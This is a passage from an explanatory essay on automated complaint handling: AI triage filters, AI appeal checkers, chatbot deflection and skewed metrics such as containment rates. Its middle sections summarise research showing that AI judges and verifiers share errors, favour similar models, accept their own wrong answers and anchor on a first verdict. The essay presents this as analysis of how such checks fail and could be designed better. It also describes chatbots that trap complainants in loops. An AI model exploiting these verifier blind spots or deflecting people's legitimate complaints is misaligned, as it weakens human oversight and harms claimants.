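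Some complaints fit none of the available categories. A Universal Credit claimant can ask DWP through the journal to reconsider a decision, but *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found no way to mark a message as such a request, so it looks like any other message. The urgency tool searches for risk of harm, not disputed decisions, and may not flag a message from a claimant who calmly explains that DWP has miscalculated her rent.

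A catch-all category helps only if staff use it properly. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators in a trial run of the medical phone line filed 30 percent of calls under "unclear problem", though only 11.9 percent were unclear. An agency with a similar category for complaints would have to read the complaints in it, or serious ones could be missed there too.

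### Flagging more complaints

Supporters of AI sorting can reply that an agency chooses how cautious its filter is. If the agency lowers the score at which the filter flags a complaint, the filter will miss fewer serious complaints but raise more false alarms. If missing a serious complaint is much worse than reading a routine one, the agency should accept many false alarms. A precision of 15 percent, like that of the Universal Credit tool, can then be reasonable.

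England's urgent-care line, NHS 111, works partly this way. Operators without medical training, guided by software, assess each caller first, and clinicians reassess many of the calls. In the records that Sexton and colleagues studied, the operators rated 70,428 calls as needing care within two hours, and hospitals admitted 6,503 of those callers within a day. The clinicians gave that rating to only 19,984 calls, and hospitals admitted 3,592 of those callers. By being more cautious, the operators caught 2,911 more people who went into hospital, but they gave about 50,000 more urgent ratings to do it. The records cover only calls that the operators had passed on to an urgent-care service, so we can't tell from them how many serious cases the operators had already sent elsewhere or told to look after themselves.

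Suppose the agency in the 10,000-complaint example lowers its threshold so that the filter catches 98 percent of serious complaints instead of 90 percent, but also flags 40 percent of the others instead of 10 percent. The filter now flags 4,116 complaints instead of 1,160, and 16 more of them are serious. If staff take ten minutes to read each flagged complaint, they spend about 490 more hours reading, or roughly 31 hours for each additional serious complaint. That may be worthwhile to find a complaint about an eviction but not one about a late fee.

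A weak filter has to flag many more messages than a strong one to catch the same share of serious complaints. To catch 85.5 percent of the hazardous Medicaid messages, Basu and colleagues had to flag 729 of every 1,000 messages, and they still missed 12 hazardous ones. Picking 729 at random would have caught about 73 percent. Another method, which sent a message to a clinician if at least two of the tools they tested flagged it, caught 94 percent but flagged 878 of every 1,000. At that rate, the clinic might as well have someone read every message and use the software only to decide which to read first.

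Flagging complaints too readily can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Huibers and colleagues warn that overestimating urgency can overload a service and delay care. If the agency's staff have time to read only 2,000 of the 4,116 flagged complaints, some of the 196 serious ones may go unread.

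## Whether the sorter repeats the first system's mistakes

The most important complaints about automated decisions concern cases that a program has already got wrong. A second program that filters these complaints will catch most of the first one's mistakes if its own mistakes are unrelated, but none if it makes the same ones, however accurate both programs are on average.

### The arithmetic of a second check

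Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 wrongful decisions, everyone affected complains, and a second program rules on the complaints. Let *s* be the share of wrongful decisions whose cause also misleads the second program, and *e* its error rate on the rest. The share it wrongly upholds is:

*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

With *e* = 0.2 and *s* = 0, the program upholds 200 of the 1,000. With *s* = 0.6, it upholds 600 because of the shared cause and a fifth of the other 400, or 80, for a total of 680.

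| Wrongful decisions upheld, out of 1,000 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 200 | 50 |
| *s* = 0.3 | 440 | 335 |
| *s* = 0.6 | 680 | 620 |

When *s* is high, improving the program helps little. Cutting *e* from 0.2 to 0.05 helps 150 more people if *s* is 0, but only 60 more if *s* is 0.6. In the second case, adding a third program with the same blind spot would still leave at least 600 people with wrongful decisions.

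A supplier who tests the sorter on mistakes from elsewhere can fail to notice that it repeats the first system's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated checks, argues that the test has to use the first system's errors. An agency could start with decisions that a tribunal or ombudsman later overturned, although these will include few mistakes that nobody has noticed.

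Both programs may make the same mistake because they use the same faulty record, share a rule or training data, or are similar models.

### The same wrong record

HMRC, the British tax authority that pays child benefit, checked claimants' names against Home Office travel data to find those who had moved abroad. It opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, which began in August 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRCs use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). *'Deeply troubling'*, from the news site The Detail, reports that almost 15,000 of the parents HMRC targeted were legitimate claimants.

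One of the parents, Simon Pilbrow, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* says that HMRC wrote to tell him it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit. HMRC asked him to complete a 12-page form.

A program or an official checking Pilbrow's complaint against only the travel data would find the same return missing, so *s* is 1 in both cases for mistakes like this one.

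HMRC already held better evidence. Many of the parents were still working and paying tax in Britain, but HMRC suspended their payments before checking their work and tax records, according to IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires*. HMRC later used employment records to confirm which families still lived and worked in the country, as GB News' *‘We’re very sorry’* reports. Employment records also have gaps, since they don't show stay-at-home parents, but those gaps are unrelated to missing flights. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, HMRC (2026) accepted that it had made errors when it first used the travel data.

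Human reviewers who work from an AI summary also miss what it leaves out. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes using language models to summarise evidence and write justifications at the appeals stage.

### The same rule or training data

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police violence. Meta had wrongly added the image to a bank of forbidden pictures, so its software removed the post as a match. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) and warned that these banks can amplify the effect of one wrong decision. Of the 215 users who appealed after losing posts with this image, 98 percent won. But the image stayed in the bank, and the software kept removing posts that contained it until the Board took up the case.

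These appeals succeeded because the review didn't just repeat the match. A checker that treated the bank as authoritative would have rejected all 215. But the successful appeals didn't correct the fault, because nobody used them to clean up the bank. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of repeated false positives.

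A misread policy is harder to detect than a misclassified picture. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) point out that the second review of a removal "shares the platform's policy, training and tooling". If reviewers and auditors misread a rule the same way the original software did, fewer appeals succeed and the audit looks better than it should.

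In the example above, suppose a misread rule caused the 600 wrongful decisions that the second program was bound to uphold. The program reversed 320 of the other 400. An auditor who misreads the rule in the same way will count only those 400 as mistakes and report that appeals corrected 80 percent of them, when appeals actually corrected 32 percent of all 1,000 mistakes.

The paper is purely theoretical, and it also describes an effect in the opposite direction. Platforms sometimes reverse removals for reasons other than merit, such as goodwill, which makes the number of corrected mistakes look too high. The paper doesn't establish which effect is larger.

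Training data can spread a mistake in much the same way. Human reviewers' decisions on appeals helped to train Meta's models. If those reviewers often mistook satire for abuse, a model that bans accounts and a model that reviews appeals could both learn to make that mistake, even if different companies built them.

### The same or a similar model

Researchers have mostly studied shared errors with benchmark questions, and seldom with anything like a complaint channel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. They tested 71 of these on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match in a third of these cases. Models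 from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the others' answers. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer correct, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA:

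(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two programs each decide 90 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of cases (81 percent where both are right and 1 percent where both are wrong). If they agree on 91 percent instead, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Each program then repeats 55 percent of the other's mistakes, compared with 10 percent if their mistakes were unrelated.

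Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the favourable marks. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

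Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When two programs have the same error rate on yes-or-no judgements, this correlation replaces *s* in the formula. With *e* at about 0.08, a model that rechecked another's mistakes without seeing its verdict would repeat about 60 percent of them. The true figure may be lower, because a mistake in the answer key is counted as a shared error by all the models that answered correctly.

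The test closest to a real review used messages from a company's compliance system. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that a classifier built on a small Llama model had mislabelled, according to human labels. GPT-4.1 wasn't shown the classifier's label, but it chose the same wrong label for 65.8 percent of the messages and the right one for 21.6 percent. It was right on 76.3 percent of 219 other messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it did much worse on the messages where a second opinion would have been useful. Some of those messages may have been hard for any model, and the two groups contained different mixes of messages, so the gap doesn't measure shared blind spots alone.

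### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also approve a decision because it made that decision itself, though the evidence for such a bias is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty about the answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a large preference for AI-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference persists when judges mark against fixed criteria, and that it is stronger when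 a model recognises its own output.

For complaints, whether a model accepts its own mistakes matters more than whether it favors its own prose. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models, which answered questions about medical images and then checked answers. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

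### Using a different model

An agency can respond by giving appeals to a different model, and there is good evidence that this helps somewhat. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models improved results most when they checked answers from a different model family, and least when they checked their own. Among models from different families, those that produced more similar solutions accepted more of each other's wrong answers.

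Checking also helped more with maths and logic than with questions that depend on knowledge. A wrong sudoku answer is easy to spot, but recognising a wrongful ban may require knowledge of context that the first program lacked.

A checker from another supplier may still repeat many of the first system's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. The errors of small, freely downloadable models were almost uncorrelated with those of leading models (0.07), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By those figures, a small model would repeat roughly 43 percent of a leading model's mistakes, compared with 48 percent for another company's leading model. The small model would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct answers, so an agency that relied on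 it would reverse many correct decisions.

The agency could also ask a panel of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The panel had about 2.2 independent votes by the usual formula, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges (here 9) and *r* is the average correlation between their errors (here 0.39). Kohli estimated that panels of people had roughly twice as many independent votes, although the right answers also came from people. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and some of the sentence pairs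 were ambiguous.

Models' errors can overlap less on other tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was unusually strict on the coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements. An agency would therefore have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

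Using a different model helps little when the mistake came from a wrong record or a bad rule. The new model would read the same doubled income in the tenant's file, and a more capable model may just apply the bad rule more consistently.

### Adding new evidence

New evidence from the complainant, such as the tenant's payslips, is the best way to correct a wrong record. But the checker has to be able to tell genuine payslips from forged ones and let the genuine ones override the record.

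Evidence is less useful against a bad rule. A cartoonist can explain that a drawing is satire, but the explanation won't help if the checker must reject anything that matches the image bank. Somebody needs the power to remove the image from the bank or change the rule.

When a similar model has misread the facts, the agency can ask it a narrower question. Jin and colleagues tried this in cases where a model had accepted one answer but gave a different one on a fresh attempt. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers, then had a fresh copy look for that detail without seeing either answer. This led the models to withdraw 23.9 percent of their wrong acceptances, but also 12.1 percent of their correct ones. A benefits agency could ask a program when the employer paid each month's wages, instead of asking whether the decision to stop the benefit was right.

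### Hiding the first verdict

An agency can also hide the first program's decision from the checker. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on their 222 mislabelled messages. Hiding the classifier's wrong label nearly doubled the share of messages that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 11.3 to 21.6 percent. But GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong label as the classifier 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent when it could see the label.

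Telling the model to ignore the first label is less reliable than hiding it. GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5 percent of the mislabelled messages when it could see the label but was warned to ignore it, and 29.7 percent when it couldn't see the label. Jin and colleagues found that hiding the first answer helps even less when a model rechecks its own work. In 79 percent of cases where a model had been wrong, its new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it.

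A first verdict can influence even a checker that gathers its own evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false warning from an earlier "expert" check, and it still marked the transfer as failed. People also tend to defer to a program's verdict, so an agency has reason to hide the first system's verdict from both the AI sorter and human reviewers.

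The agency has to tell whoever reviews Camille Hanson's ban that Meta accused her of fraud, or the reviewer won't know what to look for. But it can withhold the first program's confidence score and reasoning until the reviewer has written down their own conclusion.

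## How people are turned away without a refusal

A second program can correct the first one's mistakes only when it decides a complaint, and people who are quietly deflected never get a decision. Jasmine Ault at least got a refusal from Meta that she could show to a reporter. When someone gives up after forty minutes with a chatbot, there is no decision for them to appeal or for the organisation to explain.

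### Where complaints stall

Suppose the tenant whose housing payment stopped tells the agency's chatbot that her income is recorded incorrectly. The chatbot explains how income affects payments and asks whether that helped. She says no, and it shows her the opening menu again.

Bank customers complained about such loops before language models became common. *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimated that about 37 percent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers stuck in loops without reaching a person, and warned that a chatbot might not recognise when someone was invoking their rights under federal law. Most of those chatbots were simpler than today's. A current model would probably understand the tenant, but it will still keep her in a loop if it can't reopen her case or pass her to someone who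 can.

Software can also record a complaint as an enquiry. British financial firms generally have eight weeks to send a complainant a final response, which must mention the Financial Ombudsman Service. A customer who asks "Why did you block my card?" may be complaining, but if the bank's software logs an enquiry, the bank sends an explanation instead of a final response. The customer could still go to the ombudsman after eight weeks, but may not know this.

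Sometimes a help article takes the place of a complaint form. A tenant clicks "Disagree with a decision" and gets an accurate page on how the agency calculates income. The only thing she can fill in is a box at the bottom for rating whether the page was useful.

If she does find the form, the agency may ask for payslips and close the file after seven days without a reply. Her employer takes ten days to send them, so the agency records that the case ended because she stopped responding, and she has to start again.

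Delay can also make people miss a legal deadline. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) gives an invented example from New Zealand, where employees have 90 days to raise most grievances with their employer. A worker dismissed 80 days ago phones a law firm, whose AI assistant applies the firm's criteria and turns the caller away. No lawyer sees the enquiry, and the worker assumes the answer reflects the strength of the case. Ten days later the deadline passes, and the worker can then raise the grievance only with the employer's consent or an official body's permission.

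Some appeal deadlines start before the person knows there is a decision to contest. On 21 July 2026, Google stopped letting advertisers use their accounts to appeal decisions more than six months old, and announced the change the same day, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads kills appeals for policy decisions over 6 months old* (2026). The six months run from the decision, even if a business discovers it much later, for example when a new agency takes over its advertising. Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision* directs these advertisers to customer support instead.

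### What the containment rate hides

Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. Suppose an agency's chatbot receives 1,000 contacts and 700 of them end this way. The chatbot solves the problem in 400 of those cases, while 200 people give up and 100 try elsewhere. The containment rate is 70 percent, but the chatbot resolves only 40 percent of all contacts.

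Now suppose the agency removes its phone number from the chatbot's last screen, and another 100 people who would have reached a human give up.

| | Number shown | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the chatbot | 400 | 400 |
| Gave up | 200 | 300 |
| Tried elsewhere | 100 | 100 |
| Reached a person | 300 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Resolved by the chatbot | 40% | 40% |

The chatbot hasn't helped any more people, but its containment rate has risen by ten points. The agency can also count the same failure more than once. If the 100 people who tried elsewhere return to the chatbot the next day and get stuck again, the agency records 100 more contained contacts.

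Commercial contracts can reward this confusion. Intercom, which sells a customer-service AI called Fin, has charged clients 99 cents for each resolution. Resolutions include conversations in which the customer leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. Many of those customers got what they needed, but the conversation with the tenant who took "Glad we could help" for a final answer would count too.

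Official reports can blur the same distinction. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) uses the category "decision omitted" for complaints that are withdrawn, that need no action, or that end with the person changing the content so that it no longer breaks the rules. In the first half of 2025, about a quarter of the complaint outcomes for Google's app store (8,276 of 32,968) were in this category. Some developers presumably accepted that Google was right, but others may have thought it was wrong and changed the app because that was easier than arguing.

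### Why hassle can be profitable

Lipsky's clerks used queues and discouragement to ration their time, but a company can also use the same methods to save money. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a complaints department with two levels. Level 1 agents take every call but can offer only limited compensation. To get more, the customer has to spend extra time and effort to reach a manager at Level 2.

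*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about the research, describes an Indian call centre that worked this way for a company selling language-learning products. Its Level 1 agents could send a replacement or look up an order but couldn't give refunds. They told anyone who insisted on a refund to phone the company's US headquarters during business hours.

A simplified version of the model shows how this saves money. Let *L* be the customer's loss, *c* the most that a Level 1 agent can pay, and *h* the hassle of reaching a manager, expressed in money. If the manager pays genuine claims in full, it is worth going on only if:

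*L* − *c* > *h*

Suppose the first offer, *c*, is $20, and the hassle of going to the manager, *h*, is as bad for a customer as losing $50. A customer who lost $100 can gain another $80 by going to the manager, so she does. A customer who lost $60 can gain only another $40, so he accepts the $20, and the company saves $40 without refusing him anything.

The same hassle discourages false claims. If a manager would believe a false $100 claim only three times in ten, the liar can expect to gain $24 by continuing (30 percent of $80), which isn't worth $50 of hassle. Dukes and Zhu count this as a second benefit to the company. But the hassle also stopped the honest customer who had lost $60, because people give up when the hassle outweighs what they expect to gain, whether or not they are telling the truth.

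An early version of the model, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), assumed that the company honours legitimate complaints, and found that two levels are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. The company must also be able to annoy customers without losing too many of them, which is easier in markets with little competition. The Marketing Science Institute's *Customer Frustration by Design?* notes that deliberate frustration can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

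The argument that this can be profitable is stronger than the evidence that companies do it on purpose. The researchers studied incentives at more than a dozen companies and interviewed call-centre managers. But Zhu told the Star Tribune, in *'Your call is important to us'*, that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports and hadn't measured how customer service works across industries. A company might have two levels simply because managers are expensive.

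Dukes and Zhu's *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019) describes chatbots taking over the Level 1 job. Some systems monitor the tone and pace of a caller's voice, and transfer the call if the caller sounds angry enough to stop being a customer. A chatbot also removes a cost that used to limit the practice, since the company no longer has to pay someone to say no. The company can still misjudge the savings. Neely's *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 in favour of an AI voice system, then apologised and reversed the cuts within weeks.

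The tenant can't switch to another benefits agency, so the agency risks little by annoying her. But she has much more at stake than a $60 refund. If she has lost £3,000 in housing payments, then under the model she would probably put up with a lot of hassle.

That is true only if she thinks she can win. If she gives herself a chance *p* of winning, she goes on only if *p*(*L* − *c*) > *h*. If the chatbot's explanation makes her think her chance is 1 percent, her £3,000 claim is worth £30 to her, and £50 of hassle is enough to stop her. An organisation can therefore deflect large claims by sounding certain, even without long queues.

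### Two US government phone lines

Government agencies' performance figures can hide unanswered calls. In the US, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has long criticised the agency's main phone measure, the "level of service". In the 2024 filing season the IRS reported a level of service of 88 percent, although its employees answered only 31 percent of the calls it received.

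Both figures are correct. The level of service covers only the agency's main lines and leaves out calls that go to automated answers and callers who hang up before joining the queue for a person. If a phone bot keeps a confused caller out of the queue, that caller isn't counted, so the level of service doesn't fall. Some of the other 69 percent of callers only wanted to know when their refund would arrive and got a good answer from a recording, but the level of service doesn't measure how many.

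The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. The agency's published average wait excluded time spent waiting for a callback from staff. Its inspector general checked the phone figures that year and found them accurate by the agency's definitions. But the average wait doesn't measure whether callers who spoke only to the bot got what they needed.

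Neither agency's figures separate complaints from other calls, so a call to contest a stopped payment counts the same as a call to ask for an office address.

### Mandatory reconsideration in Britain

Britain has better evidence of what happens when an organisation adds a step before an appeal, though officials carried out that step, not software. Before 2013, someone who disagreed with a benefit decision could appeal directly to an independent tribunal. DWP, the benefits department, would look at the decision again, and if it didn't change the decision, the appeal went ahead.

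In 2013 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions introduced mandatory reconsideration, which required claimants to ask the department to reconsider its decision and wait for an answer before lodging an appeal themselves. Previously, claimants who did nothing after the department's second look still got a hearing, but now their case ended there.

Social security appeals to the tribunal fell 78 percent, from about 507,000 in 2012/13 to about 112,000 in 2014/15. Mandatory reconsideration didn't cause all of the fall. DWP was also making far fewer decisions about whether people were fit for work, because its contractor had fallen behind and was leaving the contract. Some claimants also got what they wanted from the reconsideration and had no need to appeal. Appeals roughly doubled over the following two years as DWP moved more people onto a new disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment.

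DWP's targets give some reason to doubt that reconsideration was catching most of the mistakes. In 2017, in reply to a freedom of information request, it disclosed that one of its performance measures was for 80 percent of reconsiderations to uphold the original decision. The department would have missed this measure if reviewers had found many mistakes. In 2016/17, reviewers upheld 87.5 percent of the decisions they reconsidered.

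Claimants who went on to the tribunal won roughly seven out of ten Personal Independence Payment hearings in the late 2010s and early 2020s. This doesn't mean that seven in ten reconsiderations were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist, and a tribunal hears claimants in person and often sees new evidence.

The success rate also leaves out everyone who gave up before appealing. Suppose 1,000 people are unsuccessful at reconsideration, 300 of them appeal and 210 win. If only 30 percent of the other 700 would have won, another 210 people would be missing from every statistic. The reconsideration step would then have cost as many people their money as the tribunal helped.

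DWP could pay Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work, to claimants who were appealing against a finding that they were fit for work. It could not pay them while they waited for the reconsideration, which had no deadline. In 2020 the High Court ruled that this arrangement unlawfully obstructed their access to a tribunal.

### The suspended complaints at YouTube

An organisation can also stop considering complaints from people who complain too often. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms do this, after a warning and for a reasonable period, to anyone who frequently makes manifestly unfounded complaints. The person keeps their account but can't effectively object to anything the platform does to it during that period.

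*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. It counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints about platform decisions, compared with 438 for unfounded reports of illegal content. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints, or 92 percent.

YouTube probably didn't suspend 1.5 million people from complaining. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google wrote that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain, so it had no such suspensions to count. A separate table on advertising counts appeals instead of people. Google had suspended 114,362 appeals about ads on YouTube, and a single advertiser can appeal against hundreds of ads.

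The analysis adds the figures for ads to those for ordinary content wherever a platform gives no total. The 1.5 million suspensions are therefore probably of appeals about ads, though this is an inference from the earlier report. Even if it is right, the number rose thirteenfold in six months.

Google's other figures for YouTube changed abruptly too. Complaints about ordinary content and ads together rose from 2.2 million in the first half of the year to 7 million in the second, and the share in which Google reversed its decision fell from about 40 percent to 9.6 percent. This may be partly because the counting changed. Platforms had to use a standard template from July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

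The new template hasn't made the reports reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems in the data from all eight platforms it examined for the second half of 2025. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Google's rules for advertisers are an example of how these suspensions work. Google allows three appeals per ad. If it sees signs that an advertiser is misusing appeals, it stops processing some of them until the advertiser contacts customer support. It may also stop if someone submits too many different appeals within 24 hours. If Google suspects misuse of appeals against an account suspension, it can stop processing certain appeals for seven days.

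Rules like these can penalize people for the platform's own mistakes. Suppose a program misapplies a rule and rejects all 30 of a shop's ads. The owner appeals all 30 decisions in one afternoon. That is a sensible response to 30 wrong decisions, but a program that counts appeals per day can flag it as misuse. If the complaint filter makes the same mistake about the rule and rejects the first ten appeals, the owner will also have a record of unfounded complaints.

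### Simple questions and abusive complaints

Much of this automation is defensible, because most people who contact a large organisation don't have a serious complaint. Neely thinks a bot is fine for a question about opening hours, but not for a denied claim or a fraud alert. In the example of 1,000 contacts, the chatbot solved 400 problems immediately. If each would have taken staff five minutes, the chatbot saved about 33 hours of work. Staff could spend those hours on the 600 people whose problems the chatbot couldn't solve, provided those people can reach them.

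Speed matters to people with good complaints too. Google says it resolves 99 percent of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours, according to PPC Land. If so, an appeal made after six months is unusual, and checking old decisions takes time away from businesses whose ads are down now. But an appeal resolved within 24 hours may have been wrongly rejected, and quick resolution doesn't help an advertiser who learned of the decision in the seventh month.

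Platforms also have to protect themselves from people who repeatedly send the same hopeless complaint, but the number of complaints someone makes is poor evidence of bad faith. The large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1 percent of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, so a user who complains five times may well have been right twice.

Limiting repeats of the same complaint is fairer than restricting the person who complains. In the first half of 2025, Google's maps service and app store didn't accept repeat complaints, so they had no users to suspend. Google's shopping service suspended 40,355 users for unfounded complaints in the same period. A ban on repeats needs an exception for new evidence, or a tenant who gets her payslips only after her first complaint won't be able to complain again.

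Customers seem to care more about being able to leave the automated channel than about avoiding it. Neely cites a Gartner survey in which 87 percent said that companies using AI must offer a way to reach a person. He points out that the figure comes from an advocacy group's campaign. People also tend to agree with a demand that requires nothing of them.

### Finding the people who gave up

To tell resolved contacts from abandoned ones, an organisation has to find out what happened to people after they left. It could phone a random sample of those whose contact ended without a decision and ask whether they solved the problem, gave up or went elsewhere. If the agency in the example reached 200 of its 700 contained callers, about 114 would report that the chatbot had solved their problem. The agency could then estimate that the chatbot resolved 40 percent of all contacts, plus or minus about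 five percentage points.

But people who gave up on the agency may not answer its calls. Suppose 60 percent of the people whose problems were solved respond, but only 30 percent of the others do. If the agency called all 700, it would hear from 240 people whose problems were solved and 90 whose problems weren't. It would then estimate that the chatbot had resolved 51 percent of the 1,000 contacts, when the true figure is 40 percent.

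The agency can check the answers against its own records. If the tenant complained about a stopped payment and left the chat, the agency can look up whether the payment restarted and whether she contacted the agency again within a month or wrote to an ombudsman. If nothing changed and she never came back, she may have accepted the decision, but the agency shouldn't record her problem as solved unless she confirms it.

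The agency could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. It would show a random half of its users a button for reaching a person with the power to change decisions, and leave the chatbot as it is for the other half. If the chatbot resolves complaints, the agency should correct about as many decisions in each group. If it restores 90 payments in the group with the button and only 50 in the other, about 40 people in the second group lost money they were owed because they couldn't reach a person who could help.

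The agency could tell people plainly when it hasn't decided their complaint. It could tell the tenant that the chat has ended and the decision about the payment still stands, and explain how to have a person review it. It could also count the deadline from the day she first objected, so that she doesn't lose her right to appeal while she is still talking to the chatbot.

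## Whose complaints reach someone with authority

People who persist with a complaint don't all have the same chance of reaching someone who can act on it. In one case, an Instagram user published two posts that showed a journalist with a bullseye over her face. According to the Oversight Board, Meta reviewed them together with a third post, which called her a whore, only after she complained to employees she knew.

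Those employees had to raise the matter twice. The first time, Meta removed the insult and gave the account a strike, but didn't act on the two death threats. The second time, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account. By then the journalist had gone to the police. The Board wrote that a user without similar connections would have had "no recourse".

Her complaint deserved urgent attention on its merits, but it got that attention through her contacts, which makes the case an example of selective escalation. She was objecting to another user's posts, not to an automated decision about herself. The Board also suggested that vague guidance for reviewers might explain why Meta missed the threats, so the case isn't clear evidence against software.

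A newspaper can get a complaint heard, just as a friend inside the company can. Athenia Rodney made no progress with Meta until the New York Times took up her case. Constantin also describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, then restored a second time. Reinstating one person doesn't necessarily fix the problem that led to the ban.

Some people try to buy access. Users told the Oversight Board that they had lost their accounts, opened new ones just to pay for Meta Verified, and still got no meaningful help. Some then lost the new accounts too, for breaking the rule against returning after a ban.

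These informal routes have some value. An employee who knows the journalist can confirm her identity, which is hard for a program to do when hackers also ask for accounts. A reporter can make a company explain a decision it otherwise wouldn't. But they help only people who know an employee or have a story that a newspaper wants.

### What managers see

Selective escalation is unfair to people whose complaints aren't escalated, and it also misleads those who run the system. Suppose one fault wrongly bans 1,000 small traders and another wrongly bans 50 well-known performers. If 1% of the traders know someone at the company and 60% of the performers have an agent or a reporter who will call, managers hear from 10 traders and 30 performers.

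The second fault has harmed a twentieth as many people as the first but appears three times as common, so a conscientious manager would fix it first. Once the performers stop calling, the manager may also conclude that the company has dealt with its wrongful bans.

### Whose complaints airlines answered

Companies rarely publish how they choose which complaints to escalate, but on Twitter anyone could see which ones they answered. In *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2018) studied 173,662 complaints that customers sent to seven large US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. The airlines answered 46 percent of them overall, with American Airlines answering 57 percent and Southwest 36 percent.

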